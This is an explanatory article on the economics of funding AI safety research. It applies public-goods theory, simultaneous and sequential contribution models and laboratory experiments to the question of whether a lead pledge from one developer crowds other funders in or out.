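# Free-riding and leader contributions to pooled funding for AI safety research

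## Why would anyone free-ride on a safety research fund?

Pooled funding for AI safety research is money or computing power that several parties put into one research programme on preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI. The parties can be governments, foundations, or the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A few such funds already exist. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, those three companies were also working on a shared safety body in September 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed it, expected industry to provide most of its money.

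Economists have long worried about free-riding in arrangements of this kind. A party free-rides when it gives less than it otherwise would, or nothing, because others' contributions already supply what it wants.

Suppose the organisers of a new fund ask one developer to commit 100 million dollars before anyone else commits. The developer wants the research done, but it knows that its competitors will be able to read the results whether or not they pay. Its board might hope that a large, visible commitment will draw the others in, or fear that the others will conclude the problem is taken care of and keep their money. A government asked to go first would face the same doubt. Which outcome is more likely depends on what the parties would have done if nobody had gone first, so that case comes first.

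### Which parts of safety research are a public good

A good is public, regardless of who pays for it, if one party can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can stop non-payers from using it. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits Paul Samuelson (1954) with the modern statement of the first and Richard Musgrave (1959) with the second. National defence has both properties, while a bowl of rice has neither. Anyone can catch ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A cinema audience can share a film, but the owner can turn people away, which makes the film a "club good".

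Safety research uses resources that labs compete for to produce knowledge they can share. The fullest analysis of this mix is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the inputs are ordinary private goods, since chips, money and specialist researchers that one lab is using are unavailable to others. But once a team has published a method for inspecting what goes on inside a model, a competitor can use it at no loss to the team. The same is true of open evaluations, which are published tests that any developer can run on its own models. Patents and secrecy can hold such knowledge back for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect it to spread eventually, in a field where open preprints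 and open-source code have been the norm.

Non-payers also benefit because a safety method that prevents a serious accident protects everyone the accident would have harmed. This includes people who never saw the method, so keeping it secret doesn't exclude them from the benefit.

How public the research is depends partly on the fund's rules. If a fund shared its findings only with members, the findings would be closer to a club good, and non-payers would lose something by staying out. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives radio as an example of a good that became excludable. Anyone with a receiver could once pick it up, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude people who don't pay.

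Do these properties lead to too little research? *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025)

 gives grounds for thinking so. Safety research has large spillovers, and its costs come up front and do not shrink when fewer people use the result. That is the usual case for public research grants, and it applies most strongly to exploratory work, though how much of the needed research is exploratory remains unclear. A more hopeful note comes from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of priorities from an international scientific conference, which points to research products that competing developers would find it in their own interest to share. But willingness to share a finding that already exists is cheap. It leaves open who pays for the next one.

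Blomquist and colleagues have reservations about their own framing of safety as a global public good. Their political concern is that it could spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels responsible, whereas responsibility now rests fairly clearly on the leading developers and states. They also worry that companies might invest less if others expected them to share their advances while bearing the costs themselves.

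Their third reservation is more serious, because it concerns whether the definition fits at all. Monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from work that makes models more capable, but much alignment research (work on getting models to pursue what their developers intend) and reliability improvements cannot. A developer that pays for this inseparable work may get a better product, which is a private return, and a government may prefer to keep the results from its rivals. The standard theory of public goods therefore fits the separable work best.

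### The simultaneous game

The standard model of voluntary giving comes from *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In its simplest form, which *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) also uses as a starting point, two parties each choose a contribution without seeing the other's. This is called a simultaneous game, even if the parties choose on different days.

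Write g_i for what party i contributes and G for the sum of the contributions. Party i ends up with

u_i(G) − g_i

where u_i(G) is what a fund of size G is worth to party i, in money. This value rises with G, but each extra million adds less than the one before. The other party's contribution appears only inside G. A million from a competitor buys exactly as much safety as a million of one's own, and costs nothing.

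A party that adds one more million to the fund gives up one million and gains its marginal benefit, the extra value it gets from a slightly larger fund. It keeps giving while its marginal benefit is above 1 and stops when it equals 1. The amount it would give if nobody else gave anything is its stand-alone contribution.

If somebody else gives, the party's target for the total stays the same, so it contributes only the difference. Its best response, meaning the contribution that serves it best given what the other party gives, is its stand-alone contribution minus the other's contribution, or zero if that number is negative. Each million from one party therefore reduces the other's contribution by a million, until the other gives nothing. Economists call this crowding out.

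An equilibrium is a pair of contributions where neither party would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund of G million dollars is worth 100 ln G million to developer A and 60 ln G million to developer B, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the fund is then worth about 69 million dollars to A and 42 million to B. (The formula fails for a fund near zero, but this doesn't affect the results below.) The marginal benefits are 100/G for A and 60/G for B. Setting each equal to 1, the cost of contributing another dollar, gives stand-alone contributions of 100 million for A and 60 million for B.

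In the simultaneous game, the only equilibrium is for A to give $100 million and B to give nothing. Once the fund has $100 million, B would get only 60 cents of benefit from each dollar it added, so it does best to give nothing. If B gives nothing, A does best to give $100 million. B would contribute only if the total were going to be $60 million, but at that total A would still want to add more. B is free-riding in the strict sense because it would have given $60 million if it were the only donor.

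An extra million in the fund benefits both developers at once, so its cost should be compared with the sum of their marginal benefits. The fund is at its efficient size when that sum equals 1. Bergstrom explains in his lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* that as long as the parties together would pay more for an extra unit than it costs, they can split the cost in a way that leaves both better off. Here the condition is 100/G + 60/G = 1, which gives G = 160.

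At the equilibrium total of $100 million, by contrast, the marginal benefits sum to 1.6, so another $1 million would produce $1.6 million of benefit, but nobody contributes it. The table, in millions of dollars, shows why an informal agreement to reach 160 would not hold. In the second row, A contributes 140 and B contributes 20, and both do better than in equilibrium. The last two rows show the results when one of them quietly breaks the agreement.

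| Outcome | A pays | B pays | Total | A's net benefit | B's net benefit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equilibrium | 100 | 0 | 100 | 360.5 | 276.3 | 636.8 |
| Efficient total, B paying 20 | 140 | 20 | 160 | 367.5 | 284.5 | 652.0 |
| A cuts back | 80 | 20 | 100 | 380.5 | 256.3 | 636.8 |
| B cuts back | 140 | 0 | 140 | 354.2 | 296.5 | 650.7 |

A gains 13 million by cutting back and B gains 12 million, although each would rather have the understanding than the equilibrium.

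The shortfall generally arises because each party counts only its own benefit. Free-riding by B can seem to explain all of it here because 160 is also the sum of the two stand-alone contributions, but that equality depends on the logarithm. In an example from Bergstrom's notes, two people each value an amount Y of a public good at the square root of Y. Either one alone would buy a quarter of a unit, so their stand-alone purchases add up to half a unit, while the efficient amount is one unit.

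This game is milder than the prisoner's dilemma often used to illustrate free-riding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two neighbours. Splitting the bill would leave each of them 25 better off. But each would do better still if the other paid the whole bill, and neither will pay 150 alone for something worth 100, so no station gets built. A research fund, by contrast, can be any size, and A values it enough to pay for a good deal of research alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in A's position, and suggest that great powers might supply AI safety in this way while pursuing their own interests. The expected result is a fund that is too small and paid for largely by one party.

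Inviting more parties does not increase total contributions. With ten developers like B instead of one, A still gives 100 and the others still give nothing, while the efficient total rises to 700.

The lopsided split, though, does depend on the simplifying assumption that a dollar is worth the same to a party however much it has already given away. In the fuller model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, giving leaves a party with less for its other purposes, so each remaining dollar can become worth more to it. A might then stop before B's target is met, and both would contribute. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the model, *Public Goods*, list equilibria in which neither party gives, one gives, or both do. The fuller model also has a result that surprised economists. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that moving money from one contributor to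 another leaves total contributions unchanged, provided the transfer is small enough that both keep contributing, because the one who gains money gives more by the same amount that the other gives less.

The figure of 160 also counts only the benefits to A and B. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in research that would reduce them. This problem is separate from free-riding between developers and would remain if A and B merged. If the general public valued the fund at 400 ln G, the efficient total would be 560, but a merged company would still contribute only 160.

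Companies may underspend on some kinds of safety but not others. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the value this creates for others. But competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. Their spending makes their own products safer, and customers can reward them for it. Payments into a common fund lack this incentive to the extent that competitors get the same benefit.

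### Assumptions behind the example

The example assumes that both developers know what the fund is worth to them and to each other. Real developers do not know what another 10 million dollars of safety research will turn up, and one may know more than another. Barbieri and Malueg studied contributors with private information and found that crowding out can be dollar-for-dollar, smaller or larger.

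Another assumption is that only the total contributed matters, not who gives it. That is reasonable for a fund that pays for many similar projects, but less so if the danger depends on the least careful developer or if a single breakthrough would solve the problem.

In the formula, the value of the research is also fixed, whatever A and B do afterwards. If B used better safety methods as a reason to release more dangerous models sooner, a fund of 100 million would be worth less to A, and perhaps to everyone, than the formula implies.

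The developers also get no separate benefit from giving, such as a better reputation, a say over the research agenda or early access to the results. Any of these would give B a reason to pay even with A's 100 million already in the fund.

Finally, neither can commit before the other chooses. A has to take B's contribution as given, and if B gives nothing, A does best by funding everything itself. If A could publicly commit to an amount first, it could take B's reaction into account, and 100 million would no longer be the obvious contribution.

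## If one party commits first, does total funding fall?

In the simultaneous game, A gives 100 million dollars and B gives nothing. In a 1990 working paper, published as a journal article in 1994, Varian asked what happens when one party can commit before the other chooses. In his model, total funding never rises above the simultaneous level. It can fall far below that level, because the party that goes first can commit to a small sum and leave the other to pay.

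Here, the leader is the party that commits its contribution first and visibly, whether or not it has the best AI models. The follower decides its own contribution after seeing the leader's. Economists call this a sequential game.

### Why A would commit to nothing

A sequential game is easiest to solve by starting with the last move. Suppose A leads and has committed g million dollars. B responds as it did in the simultaneous game, adding 60 − g if g is below 60 and nothing otherwise. A's decision changes because A now chooses g knowing how B will react.

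If A commits 60 or less, B brings the total to 60 and A's net benefit is

100 ln 60 − g

The fund ends up the same size whatever A gives in this range, so every million A commits is simply a million lost. Its best choice here is zero, which leaves it with 409.4. If A commits more than 60, B adds nothing and A's net benefit is

100 ln g − g

This is highest, at 360.5, when A makes its stand-alone contribution of 100. A's two serious options are therefore to give nothing or to pay for the whole fund, and it is about 49 million better off giving nothing. The table shows these and other commitments, in millions of dollars.

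| A commits | B then adds | Total | A's net benefit | B's net benefit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 409.4 | 185.7 | 595.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 379.4 | 215.7 | 595.1 |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | 349.4 | 245.7 | 595.1 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 358.2 | 262.9 | 621.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 360.5 | 276.3 | 636.8 |
| 160 | 0 | 160 | 347.5 | 304.5 | 652.0 |

The total falls from 100 to 60. B is about 91 million worse off than in the simultaneous game, which is more than A gains, so the two together lose about 42 million. Adding more followers like B would not help, because ten of them would still stop contributing once the total reached 60.

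A couldn't do this in the simultaneous game because B knew that A would want to add more to a fund of 60 million, and could hold out for that. Leading helps A only if its commitment also rules out giving later. If A can give again after B has paid, A is in effect the follower. It will top the fund up to 100 million, and B, expecting this, will give nothing. A developer that announces "no money from us this year" therefore gains an advantage only if the other developers believe it. A company that keeps telling the public how much safety research matters may find it hard to convince them.

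The result also depends on how much B cares. Suppose the fund is worth only 30 ln G to B, so that B would give 30 million on its own. If A committed to nothing, it would get 100 ln 30, or 340.1, which is less than the 360.5 it gets by paying for everything. A therefore pays the full 100 million, and going first changes nothing. A does better by committing to nothing only if B's stand-alone contribution is more than 100/e, about 36.8 million. Varian gives the same threshold for logarithmic benefits in general, with the leader paying for everything if the follower's stand-alone contribution is less than about 37 percent of the leader's.

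Total funding drops sharply when B's stand-alone contribution crosses this threshold. If B would give 36 million on its own, the total is 100 million. If B cares slightly more and would give 37 million, A can rely on B's contribution, and the total falls by 63 million to 37 million. The loss shrinks as B's stand-alone contribution rises further, and at 95 million the total is 95 million. A's gain from leading grows over the same range, from almost nothing near the threshold to about 95 million when B is nearly as keen as A. A therefore has the strongest reason to exploit its position when doing so reduces the fund least.

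If B leads instead, the total stays at 100, because B commits no money and A then brings the fund up to its own preferred level. In this version of the model, the total can fall only if the party that values the research more commits first.

### A large pledge does not shrink the fund

In the example, a bigger early pledge never discourages other donors so much that the fund ends up smaller. Once A has committed, the total is 60 or the size of A's pledge, whichever is larger. The total falls when A commits first because A is free to commit to a small sum.

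If the organisers ask A to go first, A may work out that it can pledge nothing and let B pay. The organisers may instead expect the problem to be that B gives nothing after A pledges 100 million, but B would have given nothing in the simultaneous game too.

A large pledge is still an expensive way to enlarge the fund. If A pledges $100 million instead of nothing, the total rises by only $40 million, because the first $60 million replaces money that B would have paid. A therefore spends an average of $2.50 for each extra dollar of research. This average can mislead, because the offset stops abruptly at $60 million. Beyond that point B has no contribution left to withdraw, so if A has already pledged $60 million, another $40 million raises the total by the full $40 million.

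How much A's pledge adds also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Compared with a world where A publicly commits to giving nothing, A's pledge of 100 million adds 40 million to the fund. Compared with the simultaneous game, it adds nothing, because A would have paid 100 million there anyway. An observer who sees B cut its contribution after A's announcement can tell that crowding out happened, but not whether the fund is smaller than it would have been.

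A could even reach the efficient total by pledging 160. Compared with a pledge of 100, this would leave A 13 million worse off and B 28 million better off. A wouldn't do this out of self-interest, but a leader that valued B's benefit as much as its own could choose it without needing anything from B.

### When giving leaves less for other things

B no longer offsets A's contribution dollar for dollar once the model accounts for giving leaving B with less for its other purposes. Varian treats A's contribution in this model as something like a gift to B. When A puts a million into the fund, B can have the same research as before and a million more to spend elsewhere. A richer party will usually want somewhat more of everything, including safety research, so B cuts its contribution by less than a million and the total rises.

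Suppose A and B each have 500 million dollars to divide between the fund and their other projects, and each would put a fifth of its money into the fund if it were alone. (The numbers are invented, but the form of preferences is one that Varian uses.) If A commits g, B's contribution is

0.2 × (500 + g) − g = 100 − 0.8g

For every dollar A commits, B cuts its own contribution by 80 cents, so the fund grows by 20 cents. B stops giving altogether once A commits $125 million.

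In the simultaneous game, each developer gives 55.6 million, and the total is 111 million. If A leads, it commits nothing, because each dollar it gave would buy only 20 cents of extra research. B then gives 100 million, so the total falls by a tenth. This is much milder than the earlier fall from 100 to 60, but the two developers here are identical, and in the simpler model identical developers would produce the same total in either game. Income effects, meaning the influence of a party's wealth on what it buys, therefore weaken the offset but also widen the range of cases in which going first does some harm.

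Varian proved that the leader never gives more than it would in the simultaneous game, and that the total is never higher, as long as a richer party would want more of both the public good and other things. The reason is easiest to see when both parties give in the simultaneous game. A then gives until its last dollar is worth exactly a dollar to it, taking B's contribution as fixed. If A leads instead, it knows that B will replace part of whatever it holds back, so each dollar A withholds reduces the total by less than a dollar. A therefore gives less, and the total falls because B makes up only part of the difference.

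In *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018) considered every possible division of income between two donors with the same fixed-share preferences. The total was never larger when one donor led than when both chose at once. When incomes were very unequal, the order made no difference because the richer donor paid for everything either way.

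### When A has to guess

So far A has known exactly what B would give on its own, but Varian also considered a leader who has to guess. An extra million from A enlarges the fund only if A has already committed enough that B will give nothing. Otherwise it replaces B's money. A therefore has to multiply the value of an extra million by the probability that B's stand-alone contribution is below what A has already committed. If there is any chance that B's stand-alone contribution is larger than A's, A commits less than it would give on its own, in the hope of free-riding on B.

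Guessing also adds a risk for the fund. Suppose A thinks B's stand-alone contribution is either 60 million or 20 million. In the logarithmic example, A commits nothing if it thinks the chance of 60 million is above roughly 55 percent, and otherwise pays the full 100 million. If A is 60 percent confident, it gives nothing, and if B's contribution then turns out to be 20 million, the fund ends up with only that, which is less than anyone except B wanted. A leader that tries to free-ride could easily misjudge its competitors in this way.

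### Who should go first?

To get the larger total, Varian advises having the party that values the good least commit first. With A and B, B would go first and commit to giving nothing, and A would then fill the fund to 100. Fundraisers often do the reverse and start with the keenest donor.

This is an unusual form of leadership, because the "lead donor" publicly gives nothing. In practice, the advice means letting less interested parties state their positions early, so that the most interested party can't pretend to be waiting for them.

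Varian added a result about what would happen if the parties could bid for the right to lead, with the payment going to the other party. One might expect A to bid more, because it cares more about the research. But A gets 409.4 if it leads and 360.5 if it follows, so it would pay at most about 49 million. B gets 276.3 if it leads and 185.7 if it follows, so it would pay up to about 91 million. Each of them is really bidding for a free ride on the other, and a free ride on A is worth more because A will provide the larger fund. B wins the auction and the total stays at 100. (Another of his proposals, that the parties subsidise each other's giving, changes the cost of contributing rather than the order.)

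Safety funds are unlikely to auction places in a queue, but the result suggests that the parties wouldn't settle into the harmful order by themselves, at least if B has as much say over the timing as A.

### What student pairs did

In the model, followers care only about their own net benefit. But a real follower who resents a leader's contribution of zero might refuse to top up the fund, even if refusing left it worse off, and a leader who expected that would reconsider contributing nothing. Two groups of economists have tested this with real money.

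In the usual laboratory public-goods game, which most experiments on leading by example use, a selfish player's best contribution is the same whatever the others give. The tests of Varian's model had to use different payoffs, under which a selfish follower gives less when the leader gives more.

For *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) recruited 126 students from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin and divided them equally among three games. In each of 14 rounds, every student played with an anonymous partner and could buy units of a shared investment at 10 cents each. One player in each pair would have bought 9 units alone, and the other 8. The predicted total was therefore 9 units when they chose simultaneously and 8 when the player who would have bought 9 went first.

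The actual totals averaged 8.55 in the simultaneous game and 7.15 in the sequential one. By the last five rounds, the averages were closer, at 7.16 and 6.55. The prediction was that leaders would give nothing and followers would give 8, but leaders gave 3.1 on average and followers gave 4.0.

Followers' reactions help explain why. Leaders gave zero in about 27 percent of the sequential games, and in 31 percent of those games the follower also gave zero, leaving both players with nothing from the round. A follower who bought 8 units would have earned 35 cents, but the leader would have earned $1.14. Enough followers turned down the 35 cents that a leader could earn more, on average, by giving something.

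Andreoni and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the prediction. Itaya and colleagues later cited the same experiment as confirming that sequential giving lowers the total. The average total was lower under sequential giving, but the predicted difference was only one unit, so the experiment is a poor test of whether order affects the total. It is much better evidence about who pays, and the prediction about that clearly failed.

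Followers accepted an unequal result more often in the third game, where the payoff depended only on the larger of the two contributions, so a follower couldn't share the cost with the leader without wasting money. In the last five rounds, 61 percent of pairs reached the outcome theory predicted, with the leader giving nothing and the follower giving 8, compared with 17 percent in the ordinary sequential game. The payoffs from that outcome were identical in both games, so followers weren't simply hostile to unequal results. Andreoni and colleagues take this to mean that people judge a selfish choice partly by what else the leader could have done. A research fund to which anyone can add any amount is more like the ordinary game, because the others know that a leader who gives nothing could have shared the cost.

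Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, designed an experiment in which the predicted fall was large enough to detect. They had 192 University of Nottingham students play 15 rounds with random partners. Each player had 17 tokens to divide between a private account and a shared one. The high-value player in each pair would have put 15 tokens into the shared account if alone, and the low-value player would have put in 6 in one version of the experiment and 2 in the other.

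| Experiment | Stand-alone contributions | Order | Predicted total | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues | 9 and 8 | Simultaneous | 9 | 8.55 |
| Andreoni and colleagues | 9 and 8 | Keener player leads | 8 | 7.15 |
| Gächter and colleagues | 15 and 6 | Simultaneous | 15 | 14.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues | 15 and 6 | Low-value player leads | 15 | 13.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues | 15 and 6 | High-value player leads | 6 | 10.2 |
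| Gächter and colleagues | 15 and 2 | All three orders combined | 15 | 14.3 |

When the low-value player's stand-alone contribution was 6, the total did fall if the high-value player led, from 14.3 to 10.2 tokens. The 4.1-token difference was a little under half of the predicted 9 and lasted to the end of the experiment. Each condition had only four independent groups of students, but the p-value was 0.029, about as low as a comparison of four groups with four can produce.

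Once again, the pairs shared the cost more evenly than the theory predicted. Only 7 percent of the games with a high-value leader ended in the predicted outcome. In those games, followers gave the amount that would maximize their own earnings 60 percent of the time, more than that 31 percent of the time, and less 9 percent of the time. When the low-value player led, followers held back by giving less than that amount in 49 percent of games. This may be because a high-value follower could withhold up to 15 tokens and a low-value follower at most 6. Across both orders, the leader had given 2 tokens or fewer in about two thirds of the games in which followers held back. As followers gained experience, they held back more often and gave extra less often.

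Leading also reduced high-value players' own earnings. They earned 1,203 points on average when they went first, compared with 1,289 when both players chose at once and 1,293 when they followed. In theory, they should have earned 1,340 by going first and committing nothing.

The version with stand-alone contributions of 15 and 2 resembles the case where B would give only 30 million and A pays for everything, whoever commits first. As predicted, the totals were close to 15 in every order. When the high-value player led, the split also matched the theory, as the leader paid for nearly everything and the follower rode free. The leader could have achieved a fairer result only by giving less than 15 and trusting the follower to contribute unselfishly, which followers rarely did. Gächter and colleagues conclude that the threat of punishment moves people away from the selfish outcome much more effectively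 than the hope of reward does.

Andreoni and colleagues found the same pattern in the 24 of their 294 sequential games where the leader bought at least 8 units. Followers in those games bought 1.5 units on average, and the median follower bought none. The theory's predictions about large pledges therefore held up rather well, at least for people in this position. Followers often punished a leader for giving too little, but they mostly let a leader provide the full amount when it was willing to.

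### Letting the players choose when to give

In these experiments, the experimenter decided who went first. Companies and governments mostly decide that for themselves, so it matters a great deal whether their choices would lead to the harmful order.

Suppose A and B must each announce whether they will commit early or late, before saying how much they will give. B loses only if it is late while A is early. If B commits early, it can give nothing and A will fund everything, whether A commits at the same time or afterwards. So B has good reason to commit early, and the total stays at 100. Basso, Jara-Moroni and Zúñiga-Leyton (2025) analyse a game of this type and find that the parties end up choosing simultaneously, because neither wants to be a follower the other can exploit. Total contributions are higher than with a leader.

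*Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Nosenzo and Sefton, 2009) shows that the order the parties should settle on depends on how the model represents their opportunities to commit. The order is favourable if the parties first announce when they will commit, as A and B did above.

Nosenzo and Sefton then tested this in the laboratory, using two different sets of rules for choosing when to give. Players behaved similarly under both. In a revised version of the paper, Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) report that players avoided the order in which a high-value player commits early to a low contribution, and that they tended to delay. This is reassuring about the total in a game with a fixed end, but less so for a safety fund, because if everyone waits a year for others to give, that year passes without the research. The model leaves out this harm from delay because it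 treats money as equally useful whenever it arrives.

Itaya and colleagues ran a related experiment with 110 students at Hokkaido University. In each of ten rounds, the computer divided ten tokens at random between two students, who then chose to "Lead" or to "Follow". If both made the same choice, they contributed simultaneously. According to the theory, students with similar numbers of tokens should both have wanted to lead, so that the other would contribute more. Instead, the poorer student tended to lead and the richer one to follow. Itaya and colleagues suspect that students were reacting to uncertainty about their partner's choice. Once the order was settled, the students' contributions were consistent with the theory.

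The 2018 working paper clearly reports that the predictions about timing failed, but in the later journal version, Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka describe their theoretical results as experimentally confirmed. This experiment is therefore weak evidence either way.

### From students to companies

For AI developers, the experiments are most useful for showing where the selfish model goes wrong even under conditions that suit it. The students knew everyone's payoffs, played anonymously, and could rarely or never build a reputation with the same partner. Yet many followers gave up money to avoid rewarding a leader who had contributed little. A developer that plans to commit nothing and benefit from others' funding might find that they respond the same way.

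The effect may be smaller among companies, which have more reason than students not to punish a leader. A Nottingham student earned £12.69 on average for about 75 minutes, and a follower who punished a leader gave up a small part of that. To punish a competitor, B's board would have to turn down research it considers worth the money and then explain this to shareholders.

Other differences point the opposite way. The large developers know one another and will meet again over standards, regulation and the next round of funding. A company that feels exploited this year can give less next year, criticise the leader in public, or keep it out of a later agreement. The experimenters deliberately prevented such reactions by changing participants' partners. Nobody has measured which of these forces is stronger among companies, so the laboratory figures for punishment can't give even a rough forecast.

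Companies also lack the payoff tables that the students had. If A commits 10 million dollars, B can't easily tell whether A is exploiting its position or honestly doubts that the research will be useful, and A can always claim to have doubts. The fair split is also harder to identify, so a pool of developers is more like the unequal pairs in Nottingham, where the order did affect the total, than the nearly equal pairs in Wisconsin.

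Punishment also harms people outside the game. When a student in Wisconsin responded to a contribution of zero by also giving nothing, two people lost a few dimes. If B did the same to A, there would be no fund, and the people whom the research might have protected would bear part of the loss. Organisers shouldn't count on resentment to discipline a leader, because it works by preventing the research they are trying to fund.

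Finally, the laboratory software did not let leaders change their choices. A student who gave zero could not add tokens after seeing the follower's response, whereas a real fund will almost always accept a late contribution. If B expects A to make one, A's early refusal no longer gives B a reason to contribute, and A again pays 100 million while B pays nothing.

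## When does an early contribution bring in others?

Charities open their campaigns by announcing a large gift, and telethon hosts read out pledges while the appeal is still running. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) quotes the chairman of the Johns Hopkins trustees on why the university likes to publicise donations: "fundamentally we are all followers." These practices are at odds with Varian's model, in which announcing the first gift can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

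Some evidence supports the charities. Vesterlund describes a 1984 study by Silverman and colleagues of a 20-hour telethon whose organisers tried to alternate every 15 minutes between reading out donors' names and amounts and not reading them. The segments with local performers brought in $771 an hour with the readings and $412 without. However, the organisers often departed from the schedule, and they spent more of the last three hours reading pledges because they had already decided it worked.

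A contribution "crowds in" others when it causes them to give more. This can happen only if at least one of Varian's assumptions fails. He assumed that everyone knows what the fund is worth, that even a small fund is worth something, and that followers care only about their own net benefit. Economists have studied what happens when each assumption is dropped.

### When the leader knows more

Suppose A has looked into a proposed line of safety research and thinks it would work, but B can't tell whether it would. A could tell B so, but A benefits from B's money and would want B to be optimistic even if A had never looked into it. Because A can say this without spending anything, B has no reason to believe it.

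In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) asked how a leader can get rational people to follow when they know the leader has reasons to mislead them. One answer is for the leader to make a sacrifice first. If a manager who knows how valuable a project will be visibly works hard on it, the staff can infer that hard work is worthwhile, because the manager would otherwise be wasting effort.

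In a research fund, unlike in the teams Hermalin wrote about, one person's contribution makes another's less useful. A large gift from donor A is evidence to donor B that the research is good, but it also leaves less for B to pay for. In Vesterlund's model, which includes both effects, two identical donors think a charity is equally likely to be good or worthless. A can pay to find out which. B sees what A gives, but not whether A investigated, and then makes its own contribution. A can give more at the same time as B, so A can't gain by ruling out a later gift.

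As an invented example, suppose A and B have 90 million dollars each. Each values the money it keeps at the square root of the amount, and a good fund at the square root of the fund's total. If A's investigation costs little, the contributions are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| What the developers know | A gives | B gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows whether the research is good | 10 | 10 | 20 |
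| Both know that it is good | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A knows, and B infers it from A's gift | 38.6 | 25.7 | 64.3 |

A has to give about 38.6 million because a smaller gift would not rule out a bluff. Suppose B treated a gift of 30 million as proof. An A that had skipped the investigation could then also give 30 million, B would add 30 million, and A would prefer that gamble to the cautious outcome in the first row. B can work this out, so a gift of 30 million would not convince B. At about 38.6 million, bluffing stops being worthwhile, because an A that still sees an even chance of wasting its money would rather give 10 million and leave B in doubt.

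If A knows the research is good, it does not face this gamble, and it spends less by proving its case to B than by keeping quiet. If A left B in doubt, B would give only 10 million, and A would end up giving about 40 million itself.

The total in the last row is higher than it would be if everyone had known the truth from the start. To be believed, A gives 8.6 million more than in the second row, and B cuts back by only 4.3 million in response. Vesterlund shows that a good charity can gain from donors' uncertainty in this way, although here the fund still falls far short of the efficient 120 million.

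This outcome depends on A being willing to investigate, and with these numbers A would pay up to about 17 million to do so. If the investigation cost more, A wouldn't investigate and announcing its gift would change nothing. Vesterlund also notes that if A can commit to giving only once, as in Varian's model, a charity is often better off not announcing the first gift. A's temptation to give little and leave the rest to B can then outweigh the value of the signal.

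Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested the idea on pairs of players who each kept or invested one token. A kept token was worth 1 to its owner. An invested token was worth 0, 0.75 or 1.5 to each player, with equal probability. A follower who knows only the odds expects 0.75 from investing and should keep the token. But if a leader who knows the token's value invests, the follower can rule out 0, expects 1.125, and should invest too. When the value is 0.75, a leader who moved at the same time as the follower would keep the token, but a leader who goes first and expects the follower to copy can invest and earn 1.5.

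Followers copied informed leaders, and according to an earlier version of the study, *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?*, leaders correctly expected them to. When both players knew the value, moving in sequence did not raise contributions. That points to information as the cause, since followers could have returned a favour just as easily when they knew the value. Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, also tested Hermalin's theory but concluded that leading by example works more through reciprocity than through signalling. The laboratory evidence on this mechanism is therefore mixed, though the logic of the signal seems sound.

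Outside the laboratory, *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?* (Karlan and List, 2012) tested fundraising letters from an international development charity that had a matching grant from the Gates Foundation. Both kinds of letter offered a match, but only one named the foundation as its source. Naming the foundation raised more money, and the effect lasted after the matching period ended. Karlan and List take this as a sign that donors trusted the foundation to have checked the charity. That is a reasonable reading, although a famous name can also attract attention or make a cause more glamorous. Donors may also learn something from the form of a gift. *Informative fundraising* (Krasteva and Saboury, 2018) models how they might judge a charity by whether its lead gift comes as seed money or as a match.

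An AI developer's gift can work like this only if other developers believe that the giver has learned something they haven't. The developer with the most capable models may see a dangerous behaviour in its own tests before anyone else does, or may have tried a safety method internally and found that it works. If it can publish the evidence, it doesn't need an expensive gift to convince others. Signalling therefore matters most when a developer can't share what it knows, for instance because the details would help competitors build stronger models.

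The gift would also have to be a significant expense for the donor. A pledge of 10 million dollars from a company that spends billions on computing power is too small to show that the company values the research. If the company earns most of the money back through good publicity or influence over regulation, it might give the same amount to research that it considers useless, so its competitors would learn very little from the pledge.

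Rival labs with their own safety teams probably learn the least from one another's contributions. Foundations, smaller companies and most governments can't judge the research as easily, so an informed leader is more likely to draw money from them. A public body with technical staff and access to unreleased models, like the British institute that runs the Alignment Project, could also be an informed leader.

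A signal can also discourage giving. In Vesterlund's model, a donor who investigates and finds that the charity is worthless gives nothing, and B sensibly keeps its money. This makes Varian's strategy of committing to nothing riskier for A, because it works only if B still thinks the research is worth 60 million dollars after seeing A refuse to pay for it.

### Projects that need a minimum amount

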